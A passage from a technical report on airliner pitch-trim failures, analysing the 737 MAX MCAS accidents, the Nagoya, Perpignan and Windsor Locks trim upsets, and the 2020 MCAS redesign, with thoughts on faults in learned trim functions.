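The next morning's crew faced the same false reading. They countered the first two activations with the thumb switches and then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. MCAS started again when they retracted the flaps, and the crew never used the cutout switches.

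MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. It usually paused for five of those seconds, which leaves about 13 for MCAS to move the stabiliser and the pilot to move it back. If the pilot reversed the whole movement at the slower electric rate, MCAS ran for no more than five or six seconds on average before the pilot interrupted it. This rough estimate suggests that the captain responded to most activations in close to the assumed time.

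The captain trimmed as the assessment assumed a pilot would, and the aircraft remained controllable while he continued. The assessment did not cover the effect of having to do this 20 times with the stick shaker running. KNKT found that the captain handed control to the first officer near the end of the flight, and that the first officer's trim inputs were too short to cancel the stabiliser's movements. The mistrim then built up within a few activations.

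#### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, less than a minute after the aircraft began its take-off run from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. EAIB reconstructed the rest of the flight almost second by second. The times below are measured from the start of the first MCAS movement.

- **0 seconds.** With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds. The stabiliser moves from 4.6 to 2.1 units (one unit is one degree, and lower numbers are further nose-down). The captain is pulling with about 90 pounds.
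- **14 seconds.** The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds, which brings the stabiliser to 2.3 units.
- **22 seconds.** MCAS trims again. The captain counters after about six seconds and holds the switch for nine, bringing the stabiliser back to 2.3 units.
- **35 seconds.** The first officer twice suggests the cutout switches, and the captain agrees.
- **38 seconds.** The crew cuts out the trim at an airspeed of 332 knots. MCAS issues a third command five seconds later, but the stabiliser does not move.
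- **1 minute 49 seconds.** The first officer tries the wheel. Within about five seconds he reports that it is not working.
- **3 minutes 11 seconds.** The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs with the thumb switches, so the crew must have restored electrical power. They also try to engage the autopilot, without success.
- **3 minutes 21 seconds.** MCAS trims nose-down for five seconds, moving the stabiliser to 1.0 unit. The nose drops, and the recording ends 23 seconds after this movement began.

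The crew first responded with the thumb switches 14 seconds after the movement began, or about 12 by the NTSB's account. Both times are at least three times the assumed four seconds, and MCAS had already finished its command. The captain responded faster the second time. The crew took 38 seconds to use the cutout switches, even though they had received guidance after the Lion Air accident and the first officer named the correct switches.

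For the two and a half minutes between cutout and restoration, the crew pulled with an average of 94 pounds, well above the 75-pound limit for a short effort. After the last MCAS movement, pulling even harder did not raise the nose. EAIB gives the peak force as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 in its detailed account.

### Why the wheel would not turn

The stabiliser pivots near its rear, and a long screw raises or lowers its front edge. The motor normally turns the screw. When the motor has no power, the pilots turn the screw with the wheel and cables, working against friction and any force the air exerts on the tail.

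After a nose-down runaway, the front edge of the stabiliser is too high, and the pilots need to lower it by turning the trim wheel. Meanwhile they are pulling on the column, which raises the rear edge of the elevator and pushes the back of the tail down. This load acts behind the stabiliser's pivot, so it tends to tilt the front edge up and makes the wheel harder to turn. The further the stabiliser is from balance, the harder the pilots have to pull, and the greater this resistance becomes.

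Higher speed adds to this, because air loads rise roughly with the square of speed. For the same surface angles, they are about 2.4 times as large at 340 knots as at 220 knots. A nose-down mistrim also tends to increase the speed, so waiting makes the problem worse unless the crew reduces thrust.

Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* gives the figures from the investigators' earlier report. When the first officer tried the trim wheel, the mistrim was 2.5 degrees and the speed was 340 knots. Boeing calculated that turning the wheel needed a force of 42 to 53 pounds. Removing the mistrim would have taken about 40 turns, so even at one turn a second a pilot would have had to keep turning for about 40 seconds, although the force would have fallen as the stabiliser approached balance.

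EAIB's *Interim Investigation Report* (2020) also covers simulator tests of column and wheel forces. A post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, reproduces the tests' four-point scale, from a wheel that does not move to one that completes two turns with some difficulty. At the accident flight's trim setting, the wheel was "barely movable" even at 220 knots, and the pilots could not complete one turn. They could not move it at all above that speed, according to FlightGlobal, and the accident aircraft was flying more than 100 knots faster.

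The same tests showed why it was hard to spare either pilot to turn the trim wheel. With both pulling on the column, the pilots could raise the nose by 5 to 10 degrees, but they described the force as unbearable for the time they had to hold it. In the Ethiopian flight data, the nose similarly rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did, so one pilot could not hold the aircraft level while the other cranked the wheel.

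Pilots can ease the load on the trim wheel by briefly relaxing their pull on the control column, cranking while the nose drops, and then pulling again. But this loses height, and the Ethiopian crew was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield's elevation when it cut out the trim. Slowing down is safer if the crew thinks of it early, and trimming electrically before cutout is better still, because the motor moves the stabiliser.

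A runaway at 0.27 degrees a second produces the 2.5-degree mistrim used in the wheel tests in just over nine seconds. At normal climb speeds, a crew that takes that long and then goes directly to the cutout switches may stop the runaway but be unable to correct the mistrim. The final step of the procedure is reliable only if the earlier steps leave the stabiliser reasonably close to balance.

### The NTSB's findings on alerts and assumptions

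Six months after the second accident, the NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Its main finding was that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect their response. All three crews faced the alerts that Boeing had left out of its simulator tests, and the Ethiopian crew also had a Master Caution light. None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

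The crews on those flights could plausibly have started with any of the alerts. The stick shaker indicated a stall, which calls for lowering the nose. Airspeed and altitude disagreements each had their own checklist. The most urgent action concerned the trim, which had no alert of its own. Regulations require alerts to help pilots identify what is wrong and decide what to do, even when several occur at once. The NTSB found that the crews had no tool to identify the most effective response.

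It supported the finding with earlier work. A 2005 NASA study by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes found that competing alerts can mentally overload a pilot and narrow attention, which leads to late or badly prioritised responses. FAA researchers pointed out in 1996 that secondary warnings could hide the primary failure. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design, and found the qualitative methods unsatisfactory too.

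The 2002 finding undermines the credit that manufacturers give to crews. Engineers can establish a relay's failure rate by testing, but they had no accepted method for doing the same with a pilot's response to an unfamiliar combination of alerts, so the safety assessments relied on assumptions. KNKT concluded that these assumptions had been "consistent with current industry guidelines" but turned out to be incorrect, as quoted by The Jakarta Post (2019). The problem was therefore unlikely to be confined to one manufacturer or one function.

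The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when its safety assessment relied on immediate pilot action, and that the FAA apply the same requirement to other airliners. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for displays that direct a crew to the most important action.

The pilots' actions are still relevant. The NTSB argued that people will sometimes respond wrongly to a malfunction and that a design should limit the consequences. It did not say that the pilots could not have responded better, and this became important in the dispute over the Ethiopian report.

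### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian final report gave repeated nose-down MCAS inputs as the probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report as calling the activation "unrecoverable". The US and French authorities, which both took part in the investigation, published their own comments, a step Flightradar24 describes as highly unusual.

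The NTSB (2022) said it released its comments because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of the final report. It accepted that MCAS had driven the stabiliser nose-down but objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, a concern it repeated in further comments (NTSB, 2023). The French authority, the BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, also considered the treatment of the crew's performance inadequate and drew attention to its position in a press release, *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023).

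The NTSB argued that if the crew had fully countered MCAS with the thumb switches for electric trim, as Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's emergency directive expected, the column forces would have remained manageable, including after cutout (AIN, 2022). The flight data support this. The stabiliser was about 2.5 degrees from balance at cutout, and the motor could have corrected that in about 12 or 13 seconds. MCAS could not act while the captain held the switch. He had just held it for nine seconds, and he released it after the ground-proximity warnings stopped, while the aircraft was still well out of trim.

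The NTSB also complained that the draft did not examine whether the crew understood how airspeed affects the force on the column and wheel. The thrust stayed at the take-off setting, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots less than a minute after cutout. A crew that had reduced thrust would have needed less force on the column and had a better chance of turning the wheel.

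The sensor fault was partly responsible for the engines staying at high power. EAIB found that the false reading had corrupted the left airspeed, and that the flight management computer then stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The crew received no explicit alert, and the autothrottle display still showed that it was armed. The captain had 8,122 flying hours but only 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total.

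"Unrecoverable" therefore seems too strong for the first 38 seconds, when a longer press on the thumb switch would probably have restored control. It fits the last 20 seconds or so better. The Ethiopian report's account of what caused the accident looks incomplete without a fuller analysis of the crew.

A safety case must show how often ordinary crews will recover while dealing with all the alarms that come with the fault. Showing that recovery was possible is much less useful. Even after guidance had been written specifically for this failure, the Ethiopian crew, who identified the right switches in 38 seconds, lost the aircraft because they used the switches before they had finished trimming. If success depends on holding the trim switch for another 12 seconds at that point, the procedure cannot justify classifying the failure as no worse than major.

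### A runaway motor and a repeating command

The procedure gives fairly good protection against a motor that runs continuously. The trim wheel keeps turning, the cause is easy to identify, and cutting power to the motor stops the runaway. On the MAX, pulling the column still interrupts many runaways that do not come from MCAS, which keeps the mistrim small while the crew reaches for the cutout switches. If the motor runs at 0.2 degrees a second and the crew stops it after four seconds, 0.8 degrees of mistrim remain.

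The 2020 procedure advises the crew to trim back electrically before cutout, but some motor faults may also prevent the thumb switches from working. The crew then has to rely on acting early, keeping the speed down and turning the trim wheel by hand. If nobody stops a motor fault for ten seconds, the resulting mistrim can be very difficult to remove by hand.

The cutout switches are just as effective electrically against repeated commands from faulty logic or false data. On Ethiopian 302, the third MCAS command did not move the stabiliser because the crew had already used the switches. However, a crew may not recognise a runaway in a series of separate movements, each of which stops when they trim. They may also correct each movement only partly, so that the mistrim is already large when they cut the power.

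The 2020 wording helps with both problems, and the advice to trim first suits MCAS particularly well because the thumb switches override it. Once the pilot has trimmed back to balance and released the switch, the crew has five seconds to cut out the original MCAS before it can move the stabiliser again, which is workable if they know what the problem is.

For the MAX's return to service, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure, so it did not consider a better checklist sufficient. Its review with Boeing also found an extremely unlikely failure of the flight control computers, separate from the angle-of-attack problem, that would have required the pilots to act quickly. Boeing added a monitor between the computers to stop erroneous trim commands, so that the outcome would no longer depend on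 the crew's reaction time.

A faulty learned function would probably resemble the repeating command more than the runaway motor. A network could trim a little too far, pause, and respond to the pilot's correction with another small movement, without the regular five-second interval that gave crews some chance of spotting a pattern. There is no airline record of how pilots would cope with this. Manufacturers would have to test it with ordinary crews and with every alert that could accompany the fault. Until they had, the runaway procedure would justify little reduction in the severity of the failure.

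## Trim faults that the runaway procedure does not cover

The main step of the runaway-stabiliser procedure is to cut power to the trim motor. In three accidents involving other aircraft, that step would have come too late, changed nothing or made matters worse. At Nagoya, the autopilot trimmed against the pilot, who was pushing the column. Near Perpignan, automatic trim stopped working and left the stabiliser far nose-up. On a business jet over New England, the stabiliser did not move when it should have, and the autopilot masked the effect until the crew followed a checklist step that disconnected it.

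Engineers can look for such hazards by following the load on the elevator instead of the movement of the stabiliser. An aircraft may fly normally while an autopilot or pilot holds the elevator against a mistrim, but it is in danger when whatever is holding the elevator lets go or runs out of travel. For each mode of a trim function, engineers can list the events that would cause this, such as an autopilot disconnecting or a checklist item that removes power. They then calculate the largest mistrim that the function's ordinary logic could have built up by that point, how the aircraft would move in the next few seconds, and what the crew would have seen beforehand. This search can find hazards that arise without any failure, which an assessment that lists only failures can miss.

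### Nagoya: an autopilot trimming against the pilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. This lever sits below the thrust lever knobs and selects the mode for abandoning a landing, which adds thrust and commands a climb. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) could not establish why he triggered it, but noted that a pilot's fingers move in the same direction to grip the thrust levers as to trigger the go-around lever.

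The captain wanted to continue the landing and told the first officer to push the nose down. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would bring the aircraft back to the glide path. Because go-around mode was still selected, the autopilots commanded a climb. The table gives the commission's values, with times measured from when the autopilots engaged. More negative stabiliser angles are further nose-up.

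| Time | Pressure altitude | Stabiliser | Elevator, nose-down | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 s | 1,070 ft | −5.3° | 0 to 1° | First officer triggers the lever |
| 0 s | 1,040 ft | −5.3° | 3.5° | Autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| About 18 s | 880 ft | −12.3° | 8.5° | Stabiliser stops near its nose-up limit |
| 31 s | 700 ft | −12.3° | Pilot still pushing | First officer disconnects the autopilots |
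| 39 s | 570 ft | −12.3° | 9.9° | A stall protection adds full thrust |
| 45 s | About 500 ft | −12.3° | Column pushed fully forward | Captain takes control |
| 53 s | 600 ft | −12.3° | Column held forward | Captain decides to go around |

The autopilots were working as designed. When a pilot pushed hard enough, a mechanical override separated the autopilot's actuator from the elevator, so the first officer did control the elevator. But the override did not cancel the autopilot's trim commands, and the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser nose-up to achieve the climb. The stabiliser moved 7 degrees in about 18 seconds, or 0.39 degrees a second, nearly one and a half times the rate of MCAS.

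At first the elevator and stabiliser cancelled each other out, and the aircraft flew level. It began to descend when the first officer reduced thrust, which must have made the approach look recoverable. But it takes more than one degree of elevator to offset one degree of stabiliser, and the first officer had added only about 5 degrees of elevator when the stabiliser had moved 7. This comparison is rough because speed and thrust were also changing, but it fits the recorded flight, in which the nose began to rise again while he was still pushing forward.

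After the autopilots disconnected, the first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Six seconds later the stall protection increased the thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain pushed the column to its forward limit, but the aircraft still climbed. It reached a pitch angle of more than 52 degrees, stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

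#### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

Airbus had intended the override to let pilots regain control from a faulty autopilot. After a serious incident in 1985, it added a function that disconnected the autopilot when the pilot applied 15 kilograms of force (about 33 pounds) to the column, but the function did not work in go-around mode or during the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. The accident aircraft had this modification.

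Two more incidents, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, involved go-around mode. In June 1993 Airbus offered a further modification, labelled "recommended", which extended the disconnect function to go-arounds above 400 feet. China Airlines planned to install it the next time a flight control computer was sent for repair, but none was sent in the ten months before the accident. The aircraft was well above 400 feet while the stabiliser was moving, and the commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the mistrim.

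The airline's decision was unwise in hindsight, but the commission found that Airbus had not explained the earlier incidents clearly enough for operators to see the urgency. It also criticised the French authorities for not making the change compulsory sooner. They made it compulsory in August 1994 and gave operators 24 months to comply, whereas the FAA gave them 60 days.

After the modification, a pilot who held the nose down below 400 feet during an automatic go-around could still cause the autopilot to trim nose-up. The NTSB recommended a disconnect function that would work at any altitude and in any mode.

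#### The cues and the time available

The crew had several cues. The mode display showed go-around throughout, and the captain mentioned it three times. The column was unusually heavy, though the first officer did not report this until late. The trim wheels were turning, but they were on the centre pedestal in a dark cockpit, and neither pilot seems to have noticed.

A sound that warned of stabiliser movement would probably have helped most. Airbus had originally designed one to work in both manual and automatic flight. The UK authorities asked Airbus to reduce the excessive sounding during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing the sound whenever the autopilot was engaged. This took away the warning in the one condition where a pilot could be opposing the trim without knowing it.

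Cutting out the trim in the first few seconds would have kept the mistrim small. Disconnecting the autopilot would have done the same and also ended the conflict. After 18 seconds, a cutout would only have left the stabiliser stuck near its limit. By then the crew needed to disconnect the autopilot and hold the trim switch nose-down. Reversing the movement at the autopilot's rate would have taken another 18 seconds, and 22 seconds passed between the disconnection and the captain's decision to go around.

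The recording contains three sounds that the commission took to be the first officer pressing the trim switch before the disconnection, when the system ignored the switch. He may have concluded that the switch was no use. The captain later trimmed only in short bursts, and the commission doubted that he knew the stabiliser's position. He had flown the Boeing 747, and the commission thought he might have expected that he could safely overpower the A300's autopilot too.

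### Perpignan: automatic trim that stopped at the wrong moment

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France with seven people on board. XL Airways Germany had been leasing the aircraft and, according to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, was checking its systems before returning it to its owner. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze at altitude, as AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) explains.

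The A320's normal control law, the rules that turn sidestick movements into control surface movements, includes a protection that should keep the aircraft below the angle of attack at which it stalls. The crew slowed down at low height to see the protection work, but it could not work because two sensors were frozen. *Hands across the sea* (2011), by BEA investigators, describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A crew that was checking it would have compared the aircraft's speed with the expected value and stopped when the protection did not activate.

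As the aircraft slowed, autotrim moved the stabiliser nose-up to keep the elevator near neutral, as it normally does. On an A320, the protection also stops autotrim from adding more nose-up trim once the angle of attack gets too high. The frozen sensors disabled that limit too, so the stabiliser went to its nose-up stop.

#### The change to direct law

The crew responded correctly to the first stall warning, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, an article summarising the investigation. But by then the conditions for normal law no longer held, and the flight control system changed to direct law. In direct law, the sidestick position sets the elevator position, much as a control column does on an older aircraft, and there is no angle-of-attack protection or autotrim.

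In normal law, autotrim would have removed the nose-up trim as the aircraft accelerated. Here the trim stayed in, and the engines, which hang below the wings, pitched the nose up further as they gained power. To counter both, the pilots had to turn the trim wheel, which they seldom need to do on an A320. The wheel would have been easy to use, because on the A320 it controls hydraulic motors, whereas a pilot using the 737's wheel turns the screw by hand.

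The displays showed the message "USE MAN PITCH TRIM". Neither the crew nor a third pilot who was observing reacted to it, and nobody touched the wheel for the rest of the flight. A post on PPRuNe (2009), written before the final report, describes the message as amber and shown on both pilots' main displays. The poster calculated that for about 38 seconds only the wheel could move the stabiliser. Autotrim may then have been available for three or four seconds before the aircraft's extreme attitude disabled it again. These times are a forum member's reconstruction, but even half of 38 seconds would have been enough to start trimming.

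The message was accurate and gave the right action, but it competed for attention with a stall warning and a rapidly rising nose. It did not show how far the stabiliser was from where it should have been, and the sidestick gave no indication of this either. A pilot could have read the message as a routine note about a degraded system when the aircraft needed a large correction at once.

#### How much the trim mattered

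The French authority BEA's final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), concluded that the crew lost control after demonstrating a protection that did not work. They did not know that the sensors had frozen, and they continued past the speeds at which they should have stopped. The report listed the stabiliser only among the contributing factors. The crew did not identify that it was at its nose-up stop, did not use the trim wheel and did not reduce the thrust. The accident archive BAAA reproduces these conclusions.

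Cutting out the trim after the change of control law would not have helped, because the stabiliser had already stopped. Cutting it out earlier would have limited the mistrim, but the stabiliser was moving correctly while the aircraft slowed, so no pilot would have had a reason to interrupt it. The useful response was to lower the nose, limit the thrust and wind the trim wheel nose-down as soon as the message appeared. For a safety assessment, the important quantity is the stabiliser's position when responsibility for trimming passes to the crew.

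### Windsor Locks: an autopilot holding a hidden load

The accident near Windsor Locks, Connecticut, on 3 March 2023 began when the copilot of a Bombardier Challenger 300 left a cover on the right pitot probe, which measures airspeed. The crew rejected the first take-off when the right airspeed display did not respond. By then the left display had reached 104 knots and the right 2 knots, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The copilot removed the cover, and both displays worked for the rest of the flight.

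However, the computer that controls the stabiliser had stored the disagreement between the two airspeeds as a fault, and kept it until someone switched off the computer's power. According to the NTSB's final report, reproduced in RecallCheck's *BOMBARDIER INC BD-100-1A10*, the autopilot could no longer trim the stabiliser, and the pilots' trim switches worked at a reduced rate of 0.2 degrees a second. On the ground, the only sign was an advisory message about the rudder limiter. The aircraft's handbook classed the message as "no go", but the crew took off without looking it up.

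#### What happened in the climb

When the captain engaged the autopilot, the message "AP STAB TRIM FAIL" appeared. The autopilot still controlled the elevator, so the aircraft flew normally. As it accelerated from 238 to 274 knots, it needed more and more nose-down trim, which the autopilot had to supply with the elevator alone. A second message, "AP HOLDING NOSE DOWN", indicated this. By the time of the upset, the autopilot was holding the elevator 5.3 degrees nose-down.

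The crew looked for a checklist with "trim fail" in its title. The copilot found "PRI STAB TRIM FAIL", the only trim-failure checklist on a card for urgent failures. It covers a failure of the primary trim system, and its first step was to set the stabiliser trim switch to off. The aircraft had not displayed a "PRI STAB TRIM FAIL" message, and the NTSB found that none of the stored faults could have produced one.

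Moving the switch disconnected the autopilot, which released the elevator. The nose rose from 3 to 11 degrees in one second, and the load on the aircraft reached 3.8 g. The captain then pushed the column forward with at least 90 pounds of force, which produced −2.3 g and threw anything loose towards the ceiling. When the column came back, the nose rose past 20 degrees and the load reached 4.2 g. Both positive peaks are from the preliminary report. The aircraft's manoeuvring limits were +2.6 and −1.0 g. The flight recorder switched off during the second upward pitch, so the full range of loads is unknown. A passenger who was not wearing a seat belt died of her injuries.

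The elevator's release caused the first peak, before the captain had pushed. His reactions made the rest worse, and the NTSB listed his overcorrections among the contributing factors. It attributed the accident to the forgotten cover, the decision to take off with a no-go message and the choice of the wrong checklist. It also cited continued use of the autopilot during troubleshooting and poor coordination between the pilots.

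#### What the crew could have known

About six minutes before the upset, the copilot had suggested leaving the autopilot off, and the captain had agreed. But the autopilot was on when they ran the checklist. The captain knew this and expected it to disconnect, while the copilot thought it was already off. Neither expected the nose to move so sharply.

AOPA's *The zero-knots perspective* reports that both checklists matching the displayed messages warned of an abrupt change in control force when the autopilot disconnected. The crew had this information on board but did not open the right page. Each crew member had fewer than 90 hours on the type. Their training gave them little help, as the training provider's instructor guide covered the autopilot trim failure outside the simulator. Investigators later found that the simulator could reproduce the messages only if the person running it intervened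 a good deal.

In a flight test in November 2023, the trim-failure message vanished when the test crew disconnected the autopilot and returned as soon as they re-engaged it. When they engaged it at 162 knots and accelerated, the message about holding the nose down appeared at 182 knots, then vanished when they slowed below that speed. Slowing down before disconnecting the autopilot would therefore probably have reduced the load it released. The test crew followed the correct checklist and landed normally, although they had deliberately kept the mistrim much smaller than on the accident flight.

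Switching off the trim could not have helped at any stage, because the stabiliser was not moving. The captain could still trim with his own switch, so disconnecting the autopilot soon after the first message, with a firm grip on the column, would have worked. Waiting increased the load. The illustrative ratio used earlier for another aircraft was 2.5 degrees of elevator to offset one degree of stabiliser. If the same ratio applied here, 5.3 degrees of elevator would correspond to a mistrim of about 2.1 degrees, which would take about 11 seconds to remove at 0.2 degrees a second.

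The illustrative hazard table for a trim function rated a failure to move as minor because the pilot trims by hand. This accident shows that when an autopilot is flying, the pilot may not know that trimming is necessary, and the mistrim can grow for minutes. An assessment should therefore rate the loss of autopilot trim by the worst upset that follows a late disconnection.

### Matching the response to the fault

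The table below lists the three accidents alongside the two patterns that the runaway procedure can deal with. The responses are summarised for comparison and do not replace any aircraft's checklist.

| Fault pattern | Main cue | Would cutting out the trim help? | Effective response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor runs without stopping | Trim wheel keeps turning and the column gets heavier | Yes, as early as possible | Oppose with the column, trim back if the switches work, then cut out |
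| False data causes repeated commands (737 MAX) | Movement returns after each correction | Yes, once the aircraft is back in trim | Trim back fully, then cut out before the next command |
| Autopilot trims against the pilot (Nagoya) | Heavy column with the autopilot engaged, and an unexpected mode on the display | Only in the first seconds | Disconnect the autopilot, trim back fully and limit the thrust |
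| Automatic trim stops and leaves a large mistrim (Perpignan) | Message to trim manually, with no extra force on the sidestick | No, the stabiliser has already stopped | Lower the nose, limit the thrust and use the trim wheel |
| Autopilot holds a mistrim it cannot remove (Windsor Locks) | Messages that autopilot trim has failed and that the autopilot is holding the nose | No, and the switch may disconnect the autopilot | Fasten seat belts, slow down if practical, hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and trim by hand |

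The cases in the last three rows have little to do with how fast the stabiliser is moving, so an alert based on movement alone would have helped only at Nagoya. An alert based on mistrim, or on the amount of elevator needed to hold it, could cover all three. It would have to work during normal manoeuvres without sounding so often that a manufacturer was tempted to remove it.

Where a learned function's errors would fall in this table can only be inferred, because there are no accidents or airline service records involving one. A network that wrongly trimmed nose-down at 0.02 degrees a second would build up 2.4 degrees of mistrim in two minutes, almost as much as a full MCAS command but at less than a tenth of the speed. With an autopilot controlling the elevator, this would resemble Windsor Locks, except that there might be no failure message, because the network would be working without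 a fault. The crew would discover the mistrim when the autopilot disconnected.

In manual flight, the same error would keep making the column slightly heavier, and pilots would probably trim it away without suspecting a fault. If the network then responded by trimming back, the result would be closer to the Nagoya accident. Irregular errors would be harder to recognise than steady ones, since some would cancel out and the rest would look like turbulence or changes in speed.

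A light-aircraft accident suggests that pilots can easily miss slow trim movement. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigation body, investigated a Cessna T210M's attempt to take off from Leeds East Airport in April 2024 with its elevator trim almost fully nose-down. An intermittent autopilot fault may have moved the trim. The AAIB found that the pilot would probably not have detected the movement unless he had been looking at the trim wheel. The autopilot was not a learned function and the aircraft was far simpler than an airliner, but a pilot would have much the same difficulty detecting slow movement by a learned trim function in an airliner.

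The Perpignan pattern could arise when a learned function leaves its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Designers would probably make the function switch off at the boundary and return trimming to the crew. An independent monitor might do the same if it detected a bad command. Either response would stop the stabiliser moving but leave it where the function had put it, possibly in unusual conditions with other alarms sounding. Engineers would need to limit the mistrim the function could build up before the handover, and to show that an ordinary crew could correct it.

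## Limiting the trigger and the authority

A crew can correct a trim fault more easily if the trim function cannot move the stabiliser far. How far it can move the stabiliser depends on which sensors trigger it, how the computers compare their readings, how much movement it may command and how often, and how the pilot can interrupt it. Boeing changed most of these before the 737 MAX returned to service, so the redesigned MCAS is a good example of a fixed-rule function with limits.

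The table pairs each fault with the change that addresses it, based on the FAA's review of the aircraft. The last column is an inference about what each change would not fix on its own.

| Fault | Change in 2020 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One false angle-of-attack reading starts MCAS | The computers compare both vanes and disable MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Two vanes that are wrong by similar amounts |
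| MCAS acts again after each use of the thumb switches | MCAS activates once for each rise to a high angle of attack | A false signal that swings above and below the threshold |
| Repeated commands add up to more than the elevator can counter | A limit applies to the total movement since the first activation | A mistrim that already existed at that point |
| A fault inside a flight control computer produces a trim command | The other computer checks the command and can block it | False data that both computers use |
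| A short circuit between wires runs the motor | Boeing separated the wires in 12 areas | Other runaway faults, which the crew still has to stop |

### Comparing two vanes

The MAX has one angle-of-attack vane on each side of the forward fuselage, and each flight control computer now receives both readings. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, the computer disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. On the two accident flights, the readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, so this comparison would have disabled MCAS on both.

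The threshold has to be low enough to catch bad readings, but not so low that it keeps disabling MCAS needlessly, since healthy vanes often disagree slightly, for example when the air meets the nose from one side. Boeing based the 5.5 degrees on the tolerances of the sensors and on brief aerodynamic effects with the flaps up. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reports that independent specialists tried a disagreement of 5.4 degrees in a simulator, which is just too small to trip the comparison.

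Errors below the threshold still reach MCAS, but a second step reduces their effect. The computer uses the median of the two current vane readings and its own previous result. Suppose MCAS starts at 12 degrees, the right vane is accurate and the left reads 5 degrees too high. When the true angle rises from 4 to 9 degrees, the left vane reads 14, but the median of 9, 14 and the previous result of 4 is 9, so MCAS stays off. The result can rise past the starting angle only when both vanes read above it, and can fall back only when both read below it. According to the FAA, this step is also meant to reject small oscillations. If one vane holds steady at 4 degrees while the other swings between 2 and 6, the result stays at 4.

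With two vanes, the computer can tell that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to switch the function off. That is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without it. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) by EASA, the European regulator, describes flight tests in which the aircraft remained stable without MCAS, although it needs MCAS to comply fully with the handling rules. Comparing the vanes makes losing MCAS more likely, because a failure of either one now disables it. At the declared rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per vane per hour, MCAS would be lost about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, still well within the 10⁻³ that Boeing allowed. A function whose loss would be dangerous would need a third source to settle the disagreement.

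MCAS still runs on a single vane in one case, when the electrical circuit of the other vane fails. The aircraft's air data unit identifies the failed vane and marks its reading as invalid, and MCAS continues with the working one. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a second failure would cause a single activation of at most 2.5 degrees.

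The probability of two vanes failing independently on a one-hour flight is about 10⁻¹⁰. But if one vane failure in 100 came from a cause that affected both vanes, such as careless washing or ice, the rate of double failures would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher. At Perpignan, water froze in two of the A320's three sensors on the same flight. Vanes frozen at a normal cruising angle would prevent MCAS from activating rather than trigger it, but the example shows why a manufacturer should not rely only on comparing sensors.

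### One activation per event

MCAS now resets only when the measured angle of attack has fallen far enough below the threshold; using the thumb switches no longer resets it. It also activates only if the angle rises through the threshold once the flaps are up and the pilot is flying manually. A vane that is already stuck high when the crew retracts the flaps therefore no longer activates MCAS. The vane on Ethiopian 302 was already stuck high at that point, so this change alone would probably have prevented the first activation.

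The pilot can still pause MCAS with the thumb switches. When the pilot releases them, MCAS may continue if the angle of attack is still high and increasing, but only up to what remains of the original command. In the earlier example of a pilot who took out one degree after every full command, the mistrim grew from 2.5 degrees to 4 and then 5.5. Under the new rule it would reach 2.5 degrees, fall to 1.5 after the pilot's correction, and stay there. When the angle falls again, MCAS reverses only the movement it has made since the pilot last trimmed, so it does not undo the pilot's correction.

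A faulty signal that kept falling and rising could still count as a series of separate events, so there is also a limit on total movement. The computer stores the stabiliser's position when MCAS first activates. If the stabiliser moves too far from that position, the computer disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. The stored position resets only after the autopilot has been on for a minute or the aircraft has spent five minutes in manual flight below the threshold, so activations close together count towards the same limit.

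Boeing set the allowance so that the crew can hold level flight with the column alone, without using the thumb or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect the limit to be needed, because the other changes should stop repeated activations first.

### Calculating an authority limit

The size of such a limit depends on how much elevator the pilot has. Let E be the elevator deflection available for raising the nose, and R the part to keep in reserve for manoeuvres such as climbing away from terrain. Each degree of mistrim takes k degrees of elevator to offset, so the largest tolerable mistrim m satisfies:

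k × m = E − R

m = (E − R)/k

The stabiliser does not stop the moment it reaches the limit. If it moves at a rate r and takes a time t to stop, it travels a further r × t, and the limit L has to be smaller by that amount:

L = (E − R)/k − r × t

The table applies this with k = 2.5, MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second and a two-second delay. The elevator figures are illustrative and do not describe the 737.

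| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator available | 20° | 8° |
| Elevator in reserve | 8° | 4° |
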